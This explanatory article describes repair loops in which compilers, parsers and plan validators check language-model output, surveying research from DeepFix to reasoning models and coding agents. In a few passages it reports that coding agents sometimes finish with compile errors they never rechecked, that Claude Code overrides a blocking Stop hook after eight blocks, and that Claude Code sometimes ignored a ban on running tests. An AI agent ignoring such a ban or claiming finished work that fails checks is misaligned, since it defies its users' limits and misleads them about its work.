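# Compilers and parsers as checkers in a repair loop with a language model

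## How a compiler and a language model work together in a repair loop

A repair loop is a procedure for getting a language model to produce valid program code, or any other text with strict rules. The model writes a complete text, and a parser, compiler or other conventional program checks it against the rules of the language. If the checker finds a fault, it returns an error message. The model receives the message along with the failed text and writes again, and the cycle repeats until the checker accepts the result or the attempts run out. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as a core design pattern in software tools that rely on language models. Its broad definition includes test runs and other automatic checks as well as compilers.

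The checker in a repair loop is deterministic. It applies rules that people wrote in advance and always gives the same answer for the same text. The language model is statistical and has no such set of rules. Researchers disagree about how to ensure that the final text is correct. Some would let the external checker decide, some expect the model to get things right by itself, and others want to check the code while the model is writing it.

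### Writing token by token

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, short pieces of text (a word, half a word, a bracket) from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the code so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the code, then runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) writes the distribution of the next token as M(· | x ∘ c), where M is the model, x is the prompt, c is the code so far, and ∘ joins two strings.

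Nothing in that expression represents the grammar of Rust or C. Training on code makes the model assign high probabilities to tokens that usually fit, and with a capable model that is often enough to produce a valid program. But the vocabulary can form any string, only a small fraction of those strings are valid programs, and no step checks whether the text so far can still become one. The basic procedure also never removes a token, so a wrong token on line 2 becomes part of the input for line 3.

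Longer programs are more likely to contain errors. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule of the language, a program of a thousand tokens would have no such errors with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Real errors are not independent, and their rate differs greatly between models, so this figure only illustrates the direction of the effect. Errors are also more likely in languages that are unfamiliar to the model. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* that models writing Hazel, a research language with little public code to learn from, often used syntax and library functions from its better-known relatives OCaml and Elm.

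### What parsers, type checkers and linkers check

"The compiler" is a loose name for several checks that run one after another. A parser compares the text with the language's grammar and tries to build a syntax tree, an outline of which part belongs inside which. It rejects code with a missing semicolon or an unclosed bracket. It doesn't check what names mean, so it accepts the line `total = prcie * 2;` even though `price` is misspelled.

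The type checker catches that line. It works on the syntax tree and checks that every name has been declared and that every operation gets values of the right type, so a program cannot multiply a number by a customer's address. Some languages have stricter checks than others. Rust, a language for fast low-level software, is strict because its compiler includes a borrow checker, which tracks every reference to a piece of memory. At any one time, code may use either any number of read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it. C has no such rule, so a program that compiles in C can fail in Rust with the same logic, and a model's Rust code can fail to compile for more reasons.

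When a program consists of several files, a linker joins the compiled pieces. To compile a file that calls the function `area`, a C compiler needs only a declaration, a line stating the function's name and what it takes and returns. The linker later looks for the function itself. If a model declares and calls a helper function but never writes it, the file passes the parser and the type checker, and the build fails at the link step with an "undefined reference" error.

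How the errors divide among these checks depends on who wrote the code. Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, sorted compile errors from three sources. In C++ programs that an earlier neural network generated from pseudocode, 35% of the errors were for missing or misplaced punctuation and expressions, which the parser detects. Another 31% were for undeclared names and 18% for conflicts of type or declaration. The punctuation share was 48% for beginners but only 9% for experienced developers, for whom undeclared names made up 62% of errors. The machine-written programs came from a small translation model from 2019, so the proportions for current models will differ.

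These checks test only whether a program is valid, meaning that it follows the rules of the language, and a valid program can still compute the wrong answer.

### The loop as an algorithm

For the purposes of the loop, all these tools have the same shape. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues model the compiler as a function C that takes a string and returns a pair: a verdict, which is true or false, and a diagnostic, which is a piece of text. If the string c belongs to the language, C(c) = (true, ""), with an empty diagnostic. If it does not, C(c) = (false, err), where err explains the rejection and sometimes suggests a remedy. With that function in hand the whole loop fits in a few lines, where N is the largest number of repair rounds, that is, of new attempts after a rejection:

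```
text   := model(task)
rounds := 0
loop
    (ok, diagnostic) := checker(text)
    if ok          then return text
    if rounds = N  then return failure
    text   := model(task, text, diagnostic)
    rounds := rounds + 1
```

Only one line returns a text, and the program reaches it only after the checker accepts that text, so the loop never returns a text that the checker rejects, whatever the model writes. The loop may return nothing, because the model may fail to produce a valid text within N rounds. Without a limit on rounds, the loop might run forever, for instance when each repair introduces a new fault. In each repair round, the model may either edit its earlier text or write a new one.

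The checker's verdict keeps invalid text out, and its diagnostic gives the model information for the next attempt. Without the diagnostic, the loop would still reject invalid text, but the model would have to attempt each repair without a description of the error. A misleading diagnostic may waste a round, but it cannot let an invalid program through.

A compiler can also correctly reject a program but report the error in the wrong place. In *DeepFix*, Gupta, Pal and colleagues give the example of a student's C program whose main function lacks its closing brace on line 13. The GCC compiler rejects the program, but its error message points to line 18, the last line of the file, and reads "expected declaration or statement at end of input". GCC allows one function inside another, so it parsed the next function as part of main and detected the missing brace only at the end of the file.

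### A borrow conflict in Rust, step by step

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues illustrate the loop with a function that a model might write for a logging system. Each message begins with a header of fixed length. The function `fmt_msg` should remove the header, note whether it marked the message as high priority, and return a line for the log with the priority, the number of lines and the remaining text. The comments here are additions:

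```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {   // may change msg
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];         // refer to the header
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);              // delete the header
    let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");    // inspect the header
    let body = msg;                        // what remains
    let n = body.lines().count();          // number of lines
    format!("{} {}: {}", prio, n, body)    // the log entry
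}
```

The code parses, and every name is declared with a suitable type. The error is in the order of lines 2 to 4. The ampersand in line 2 makes `tag` a reference to the header's memory inside `msg`, rather than a copy of the header. Line 3 deletes the header's characters and moves the rest of the message forward into their place. If the program could run, `tag` would refer to the opening words of the message body by line 4, and the test for "HIGH" would check the wrong text, as happens in the equivalent C code, which does compile.

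Rust's borrow checker finds the conflict without using any information about headers or logs. Line 2 creates a read-only reference to `msg`, called an immutable borrow. The call to `drain` in line 3 needs exclusive access to change `msg`, called a mutable borrow. Line 4 uses `tag` again, so the immutable borrow is still active at line 3 and the two borrows overlap. The compiler therefore rejects the program with error E0502, which says that the value cannot be borrowed as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable. Below this message, the compiler prints the source lines and marks where the immutable borrow begins, where the mutable borrow occurs and where the immutable borrow is used later.

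That third mark matters for the repair. Without line 4 the function would be legal up to that point, since a reference that the program never uses again blocks nothing. The diagnostic thus contains the ingredients of a solution, but it does not dictate one. A programmer could move line 4 above line 3. The model in the example does something else. Its prompt now consists of the original task, the failed function and the diagnostic, and its second attempt changes a single line:

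```rust
    let tag = msg[..HEADER_SIZE].to_string();
```

The call to `to_string` makes an independent copy of the header. Copying still borrows `msg`, but that borrow ends on line 2, before `drain` borrows `msg` again. The compiler now returns true and an empty diagnostic, so the loop stops after one repair round.

The repaired function is valid and, for ordinary messages, does what the task asked. It crashes on a message shorter than the header, because Rust detects slicing past the end of a string only when the program runs. The compiler therefore reported no error, and the loop stopped.

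### A parser for a small formal language

Compilers for major languages are large pieces of software, but a modest parser can fill the same role. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, built a system that turns company manuals into tests of whether an AI agent follows procedure. As one step, a language model describes the rules of the manual in a small language that the team designed for the purpose, and a conventional program then translates the description into logical formulas. For a manual on ordering office hardware, one rule looks like this:

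```
(transition assign_warehouse_picker   ; a step the agent can take
  (params (item itm))
  (pre (= in_stock true))             ; must hold before the step
  (post (= (next picker_assigned) true)))   ; holds after it
```

If the model leaves out the last parenthesis, the parser cannot build a syntax tree. The system extracts the error message and the text that caused it, adds both to the model's original output, and prompts the model for a corrected version. It repeats this until the text parses or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. Wrong tool names and wrong argument types trigger the same cycle.

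The language also has a type rule that every entry under `pre` must be an expression that is either true or false. The system rejects `(pre booking_status "NONE")`, even though its parentheses balance and its words are familiar, because a variable next to a value is not such an expression. Adding an equals sign, as in `(pre (= booking_status "NONE"))`, fixes the error. Anand and colleagues catch such errors before the translation step, where they would otherwise become malformed formulas.

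A model is very unlikely to have seen this language in training, so it depends heavily on the prompt and the error messages. The messages were not enough for two fairly small open models that the team tried during development, GPT-OSS (20.9 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8.2 billion). Both struggled to write correct syntax and could not recover even with retries. The larger GPT-5.4 was strong enough to build the final benchmark.

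### From student programs to coding agents

The loop predates its use with large language models. In 2017, Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to fix C programs from an introductory programming course. The network took a program that did not compile and predicted one repair, made up of a line number and a new version of that line. The system then compiled the changed program. If the number of error messages did not increase, the system kept the change and gave the network the new program for the next repair. The process ended when no errors remained, the network's output marked the program as correct, the system rejected a repair, or the loop reached a fixed number of iterations. The system repaired 1,881 of 6,971 broken programs completely (27%) and another 1,338 partially.

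DeepFix used the compiler only to accept or reject changes and did not give the network the text of the error messages. That was a reasonable choice, given messages like the one about line 18.

Three years later, Yasunaga and Liang made the opposite choice with DrRepair, a system whose network took the first error message and its line number as input. Compiler messages often describe a symptom of the fault rather than its cause. In their main example, the compiler reports an error on line 9, where the program treats the variable `a` as a string, but the fault is in line 5, which declares `a` as a single character. DrRepair therefore linked each name in the message to every place where that name occurs in the program, so that the network could trace `a` back to its declaration. Yasunaga and Liang also broke working programs automatically to create about 1.5 million extra training examples.

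DrRepair fully repaired 68.2% of the same student programs, with up to five attempts at each. A simpler version of the network repaired 62.5% of the programs with compiler messages and 34.0% without them. On artificial errors like those in the training data, the two variants repaired single lines at almost the same rate (70.9% against 70.8%). Yasunaga and Liang conclude that the network without messages had learned superficial patterns in the artificial errors, which helped little with real students' mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that compiler messages can contain information a repairer needs. However, these were small networks trained specially for the task, and a general model that is already good at C might need the messages less.

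Large language models removed the need for special training, since the error message could go into the prompt. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, March 2023) describes an early system of this kind, meant to let a robot carry out chemistry experiments from instructions in plain English. The robot's plans had to be in XDL, an XML-based language for chemical procedures. Without a description of XDL in the prompt, the model, a version of GPT-3, produced no valid plan for any of ten test experiments and mostly just rephrased the instructions.

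Their system, CLAIRify, put the description of XDL into the prompt and a rule-based verifier behind the model. The verifier first tries to parse the plan as XML. It goes on to check that every action exists in XDL and has its required properties and no forbidden ones, and that the plan defines all the equipment and chemicals it uses. If the user has supplied a list of what the laboratory owns, the verifier also rejects a plan that calls for anything else. After a rejection, the next prompt repeats the description and the instruction, adds the failed plan and the list of errors, one per line, and ends with a request to fix them. The loop stops at a plan without errors and gives up after ten steps. (The pseudocode in the paper joins the two halves of its loop condition with "or" where the procedure needs "and". Taken literally, it would keep working on a finished plan until time ran out.)

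CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 published laboratory procedures, against 92 for SynthReader, an existing program that uses hand-written rules. It also produced valid plans for all 40 instructions in a simple kitchen-chemistry set, while SynthReader produced none. The laboratory procedures needed 2.58 calls to the verifier on average, including the first, so a typical plan went through one or two repair rounds. Of the 642 errors the verifier logged on the laboratory set, only 6 were failures to parse as XML, a format the model would have seen often. Nearly half, 306, were missing properties that XDL's own rules require.

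Skreta and colleagues also varied what the model received after a rejection, and this small experiment separates the verdict from the diagnostic more cleanly than anything in the earlier work. They ran each variant on ten procedures:

| What the model received after a rejection | Valid plans within ten steps |
|---|---|
| The failed plan and the bare statement that it was incorrect | 0% |
| The latest list of errors, without the failed plan | 30% |
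| All lists of errors so far, without the failed plan | 50% |
| The failed plan and the latest list of errors | 100% |

The verifier applied the same rules in all four cases and let no invalid plan through. Only the information given to the model changed. Ten procedures is a very small sample, and the result comes from a 2022 model using a language it had never learned, which is probably where a diagnostic helps most.

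The chemists who reviewed the plans found problems in some that the verifier had approved. Some of these plans set a temperature of "boiling point", which doesn't give a robot a specific temperature to reach, and others used the same vessel for two steps without washing it in between.

By 2024, Blinn and colleagues had used a language server as the checker. A language server is the background program that gives a code editor type information and underlines mistakes as human programmers type. After GPT-4 filled a gap in a Hazel program, the server located any syntax and type errors and sent its messages back to the model, over several rounds if necessary.

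Today's coding agents give the compiler to the model as a tool. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the output. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes how Claude Code gathers context, acts and then verifies the result, using type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspicious code), tests and run-time errors as deterministic signals. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for Claude Code users, recommends giving the agent a check with a clear pass or fail, such as a build's exit code (a number that indicates whether the build succeeded). For typed languages, the guide also suggests a plug-in that detects errors automatically after each edit.

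In the loop above, the program calls the checker every time. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did the same in their experiments, using a script that saved the model's files, ran the compiler and returned the diagnostics. In an agent, the model usually controls when the compiler runs, and it may not run it at all. *Trellis* (2026) measured the consequences for three recent models with public weights. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of the attempts that ended in a finished set of changes introduced at least one compiler error along the way. Of those, 30% to 74% still had compiler errors at the end. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had made at least one error and never compiled the affected file afterwards.

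Users can require code to pass a check before the agent finishes. Claude Code, for example, accepts a script called a Stop hook, which runs whenever the agent is about to finish and blocks it until the check passes. After eight blocks in a row, however, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn, even if the code still fails the check.

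## The case for letting an external checker decide

The main advocates of letting an external checker decide are Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his research group. They work on automated planning, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, a formal language that lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. A conventional program called VAL can then check a plan much as a compiler checks code. It goes through the actions in order, testing the conditions of each and applying its changes. Because the PDDL files include the goal, VAL can also check whether the plan achieves it, whereas a compiler can't check whether a program does what it was written to do.

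*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what a language model does as approximate retrieval. The model rebuilds a likely answer from patterns in its training text, without establishing that the answer is right. The evidence from Kambhampati's group comes largely from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand restacks blocks on a table. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 small Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 solved only 1 of 600 tasks in Mystery Blocksworld, a version that keeps the same logic but replaces the names of actions and properties with misleading words. Conventional planners have no trouble with this change.

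Prompting a model again after a bad answer often improves the result, but Kambhampati asks who certifies the final answer. If a person who knows the right answer keeps prompting until the model reaches it, the success may be that person's. He compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues. If the model certifies its own answer, the certificate is just more retrieved text. The remaining option is an external checker with fixed rules.

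### The LLM-Modulo framework

Kambhampati and colleagues turned this view into a general design called LLM-Modulo. The name alludes to satisfiability modulo theories, a method in which a general logic solver proposes solutions and specialised solvers check them. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and a bank of critics checks it. Hard critics test properties with a definite answer, such as whether each action is possible, the timing works or the plan stays within its resources. VAL can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics assess style or the user's preferences, and a language model may serve as one. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

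After a rejection, a controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. A critic's message can be a bare "try again", one error or a list of every error, and some critics can suggest a change to the plan. The controller may also push the model towards a different kind of plan, so that it doesn't keep varying a failed one. People stay out of these rounds. Experts help write down the rules once for each domain, and users help clarify each problem before the loop starts.

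Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner would use far less computation wherever it can solve the problem. But they point out that a planner needs the whole problem in its own formal language, whereas a critic has to cover only one aspect of it. Critics are also easier to combine than planners. The argument applies well to programming, since no conventional solver can write arbitrary software, and the group remarks in a footnote that automated programming has stuck to methods of this kind.

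With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of tasks in Logistics, a puzzle about deliveries by truck and plane. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. The group also tried a benchmark of travel requests in ordinary language, with critics that checked the budget and common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best prompting methods had produced acceptable itineraries for 0.7% of requests. The critics raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds, but most requests still did not get an acceptable itinerary.

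### What acceptance guarantees

The loop returns only texts that the checker has accepted. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a text that breaks the rules it enforces, then everything the loop returns obeys those rules. This is true however good or bad the model is, and would be true even if a program generated the texts at random.

The quality of the model determines whether the loop returns anything. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the system inherits its soundness from the hard critics, while its completeness (its ability to find a solution where one exists) depends on the model. If a random typist replaced the model, it might take longer than the age of the universe to produce a valid plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, about nine tasks in ten ended without a plan.

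The guarantee applies only if the checker accepts the final text. If the attempts run out, the surrounding software may use the last text even though it failed the check. Claude Code, for example, overrides a failed check after eight blocks.

The guarantee also depends on the checker working as intended. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026), including Kambhampati, distinguish an ideal verifier V\*, which judges every property correctly, from the verifier V that somebody actually builds, which should be as close to V\* as possible. The guarantee holds for V\*, but a bug in V can let a bad text through.

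A checker may also apply its rules perfectly when the rules are wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model", meaning the PDDL description of the domain. If that description omits a truck's need for fuel, VAL will accept a plan that strands the truck. The framework also uses language models to help write the rules, which increases the risk of such errors, although models successfully wrote the code for the hard critics in the travel study. The group relies on human experts to review the rules. Reviewing them once is much less work than reviewing every plan, but any mistake the experts miss will affect every later plan.

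For a compiler, the rules come from the definition of the programming language, and no language model needs to write them for each project.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

The group's most detailed experiment is a historical result on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model could replace the external checker, and how much the checker's messages contributed. They used 100 instances of each of four tasks:

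- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The checker was SymPy, a standard mathematics library.
- In graph colouring, the solver gives each point of a network one of a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points match. The checker was a single loop that looked at every connection.
- Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld were the planning tasks, with VAL as the checker.

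In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If GPT-4 approved, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included all attempts and criticisms so far, for up to 15 rounds. In three other conditions, a sound checker judged the solution instead and returned either a bare verdict, the first error or every error. The first error might be two connected points with the same colour, or an action whose conditions did not hold.

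The last conditions used blind resampling. GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no history or feedback, until the sound checker accepted an answer or the model had made 15 or 25 attempts. The table gives the share of instances solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
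| Sound checker, bare verdict | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound checker, 15 blind samples | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Sound checker, 25 blind samples | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, it cut the success rate from 16% to 2%, although a colouring is very easy to check. Many people had expected self-critique to help, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues object that this is a fact about algorithms, and that a model retrieving likely text doesn't run the easy checking algorithm just because one exists.

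A separate test of GPT-4's judgement explains the collapse. The model rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%), but accepted only 25 of 382 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. In the loop, GPT-4 would find a correct colouring, reject it, and then try to repair faults that did not exist. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. When the rounds ran out, the system was left with a later and usually worse attempt. GPT-4 also rejected 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld.

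A sound checker that also accepts every correct answer, as these did, prevents this. Any instance the model solves on its first attempt stays solved, so the loop can't do worse than a single attempt. In every remaining failure, GPT-4 found no correct answer in time.

Blocksworld was the exception, where self-critique raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 was a more accurate checker there, rejecting only 24 of 155 correct plans (15.5%), but it still accepted 64 of 345 wrong ones. With VAL as the checker, the success rate was slightly higher, at 60%, even when the feedback was only whether the plan was correct.

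Stechly and colleagues write that the three levels of feedback made very little difference, and conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That is a fair reading of the graph colouring results, which all lie between 34% and 44% with a sound checker, where a few points either way could be chance. It doesn't fit Blocksworld, where reporting the first error gave 87%, compared with 60% for a pass-or-fail verdict alone and 68% for 15 samples generated without feedback. With 100 instances, gaps that large are unlikely to be chance. The same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, so GPT-4 may have been able to use a diagnostic only in a domain it already partly understood.

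Error messages mattered far more in CLAIRify, the system for chemistry plans, than in graph colouring. CLAIRify's model was writing an unfamiliar language, and each message gave it information about the language's rules, whereas GPT-4 already knew the rules of graph colouring. Controlled studies of error messages in code, covered later, are a better guide to compilers than either experiment.

Blind resampling uses the same short prompt each time, while a loop that keeps its whole history has to process a longer prompt every round, so resampling allows more attempts on the same budget. But more attempts help only up to a point. If GPT-4 had had the same 16% chance of solving every graph, 15 independent attempts would have solved about 93% of them. The actual figure was 40%, and ten more attempts added only four points, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance of solving a large share of the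 graphs. Taking many samples without a checker didn't help. When the system chose the most common of 15 answers, it solved 14% of the graphs and 42% of the Blocksworld tasks, about the same as with one attempt.

### Tasks without a sound checker

One objection is that sound checkers exist only for formal matters. No program can certify that an essay is good, and even where a checker is possible, someone has to write it. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, consider it unrealistic to expect a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) states that external verification tools require significantly more development work and computing, and proposes a prompting method, AoT+, that can outperform earlier methods that used them.

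Kambhampati accepts the first part of the objection. He calls essay writing a tacit-knowledge task, for which a sound checker is not feasible. He adds that without a checker it is easy to overrate a model's criticism, because nobody can show that it is wrong. For tasks that are partly formal, Kambhampati and colleagues would combine several partial critics. They compare this to the planning of NASA missions, where each specialist can at most report having no objection to a plan. The travel study took the same approach. Such a system guarantees only what its hard critics cover, so an itinerary may be within budget and still make for a dull holiday.

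This objection is weak against using a compiler to check whether code is valid, because the compiler already exists and a failed check uses few resources. It is stronger when the check is for whether the program does what the user wanted. Kambhampati and colleagues list unit tests among the possible hard critics, but a test covers only the inputs its author thought of. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on another input, so tests are not a sound checker of whether it does what the user wanted.

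### Reasoning models

The second major objection is that newer models may not need the help. The finding that GPT-4 had poor judgement applies to only one model, and Bohnet and colleagues have since raised a later model's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% through self-critique alone. A larger change came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, soon after their release. They found that o1-mini solved 96% of a graph-colouring set on which GPT-4 had managed 16%, and that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 small Blocksworld tasks.

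The group answered with harder tasks. It built Blocksworld tasks with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, and larger graphs with 20 points and about 60 connections. It also added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a small maze. On these and two travel benchmarks, the team compared a single answer from o1-preview with a loop of up to ten rounds around the same model and a sound checker:

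| Task | o1-preview alone | With a sound checker | Cost alone | Cost with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld (110 tasks) | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Hard graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel itineraries (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

The loop clearly helped the stronger model too. Valmeekam and colleagues did not try blind resampling here, so it is unclear whether the feedback or the extra attempts produced the improvement. They acknowledge that they could not tell how o1 used the criticism, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning.

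o1-preview was also given 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but it could not show that the tasks are impossible, because it judges one plan at a time. The loop would run out of attempts, as it does on a hard task that has a solution.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that safety-critical work needs guarantees, which high accuracy alone doesn't provide. When a model is right 97.8% of the time, its output doesn't show which 2.2% of the answers are wrong. They also argue that a cheap model with a checker can beat an expensive model without one. On a calendar scheduling benchmark, o1-mini got 94% right for $2.70, while the small GPT-4o-mini got 97% right for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds with a checker.

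The group's position had shifted somewhat by 2025. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, call reasoning models "better generators", which make good guesses more often but still make mistakes. They attribute much of the improvement to checkers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was trained on questions whose answers a program can verify. The model wrote several answers to each question, the program scored them, and training made answers like the successful ones more likely. The article describes this as a form of LLM-Modulo at training time, which moves part of the checker's work into the model. This account explains why models have improved most where checkers exist, but it also implies that a model can learn to avoid many of the mistakes a checker would otherwise have to catch.

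A model's reasoning may be weak evidence for its answer, even when it is convincing. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls reasoning traces "mumblings", whose meaning may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. His laboratory showed in 2025 that replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. Bhat and colleagues avoid relying on the text of the trace. Their system interrupts the model at intervals, asks it to state its current solution in a fixed format, and checks that solution.

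Later models have overturned the claim that language models can't plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them in one attempt each, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings, a change that had earlier cut GPT-4's score to almost zero.

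Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. They did so because, as Kambhampati's group had argued, a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, and the model is not guaranteed to find a plan where one exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and they needed VAL to identify those tasks.

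## The case for relying on the model itself

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than the best conventional planner, with one attempt at each task and no access to a checker. If models can do that, repair loops may be necessary only for weaker models.

A checker changes nothing when the text is already valid, and models seldom make syntax errors in Python, C or JavaScript because they were trained on so much of each. Reasoning models also review their work before answering, so they may correct some errors without a checker. Each repair round takes time and tokens. Unlike a compiler, the model has the request as input, so it can assess whether the code serves its purpose. In the `fmt_msg` example, a model told that the function is for a logging system could flag the possibility of messages shorter than the header.

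### Coding agents that may not run code

The best evidence on whether running code is worth the tokens it uses comes from an experiment that restricted coding agents' ability to do so. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) mentions recent work on frontier models in which forbidding the agent to execute code did little harm and saved many tokens. That description fits *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public Python projects such as Django. The agent gets the project and a bug report, and the benchmark runs its own tests to check the fix.

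Lin and colleagues ran every agent on every task under five conditions, from no execution to unlimited execution, for a total of 3,000 runs. In the strictest condition, the team used the prompt to forbid the agent from running tests or project scripts, and left out the libraries the projects need. The agent could still search and read files and run simple Python commands.

| Agent and model | Bugs fixed without execution | Bugs fixed with unlimited execution | Tokens saved without execution |
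|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 | 56–62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 | 1–14% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 26–68% |

For the two commercial agents, the average difference was 1.25 percentage points, well within chance. Claude Code also finished in about half the time. These agents edited the code only once in 54% to 66% of cases, and when they succeeded, they had nearly always found the right file without running anything. When they failed, their own tests were a poor guide to whether the patch worked. Claude Code tested its patches for 80 of the bugs it fixed in neither condition, and its tests passed at least once for 65 of them. Codex's tests passed at least once in all 52 such cases.

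The small open model did best when limited to one test run, fixing 31 bugs. With unlimited runs, test output took up much of its context (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and it often finished without producing a patch.

With 100 tasks in each half of the sample, only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to show that the difference is below five points. Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban, so Lin and colleagues repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked. It fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when execution was allowed. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Claude Code wrote the same patch in both conditions only 24% of the time, and Codex 1%, so they probably weren't recalling the fixes word for word, but they could still have remembered them less exactly.

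The larger problem with applying this to compilers is that the experiment removed test runs. Python has no compile step that checks types, so the study can't show what an agent would lose without a Rust or C++ compiler. As with the planning tasks, telling Claude Code's 127 successful fixes from its 73 failures required an outside check, in this case the benchmark's tests.

### Moving the checker into training

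Some of a model's skill at writing valid code comes from checkers. Developers can run a repair loop before releasing a model and train the model on the results.

One way is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of selected examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCoder-32B*, describe how they built 2.5 million examples for a model that writes industrial code, such as chip designs in the language Verilog and software for microcontrollers. Their procedure produces repair records as follows:

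1. The team turns a real task into an instruction that states the requirements, the interface, the target platform and the scripts for checking a solution.
2. Several methods generate candidate solutions. Some candidates come from strong language models, others from altering or translating existing code.
3. Each candidate goes through the tools that engineers use, such as a compiler and a hardware simulator.
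4. If a candidate fails, the system saves the diagnostic (or the log, or the input that caused the failure) and uses it with the failed code to generate a repair.
5. The tools check the repair. If it passes, the failed attempt, the feedback and the fix together become one training example.

In fine-tuning, the model receives the failed attempt and the diagnostic as input, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens of the fix more probable. The training set also contains correct first solutions and improvements to code that already worked. Scores on most of nine industrial benchmarks rose as the team increased the fine-tuning data from 83 million to 250 million tokens. That comparison varied all three kinds of example together, so it doesn't show how much the repair records contributed. Training on such records should also make a model better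 at using diagnostics, so it should produce better code both with a compiler and without one.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that DeepSeek used for R1, needs no worked solutions, because a checker scores the model's own attempts. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in a group for the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward r_i, its advantage, which determines how far training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens, is

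A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

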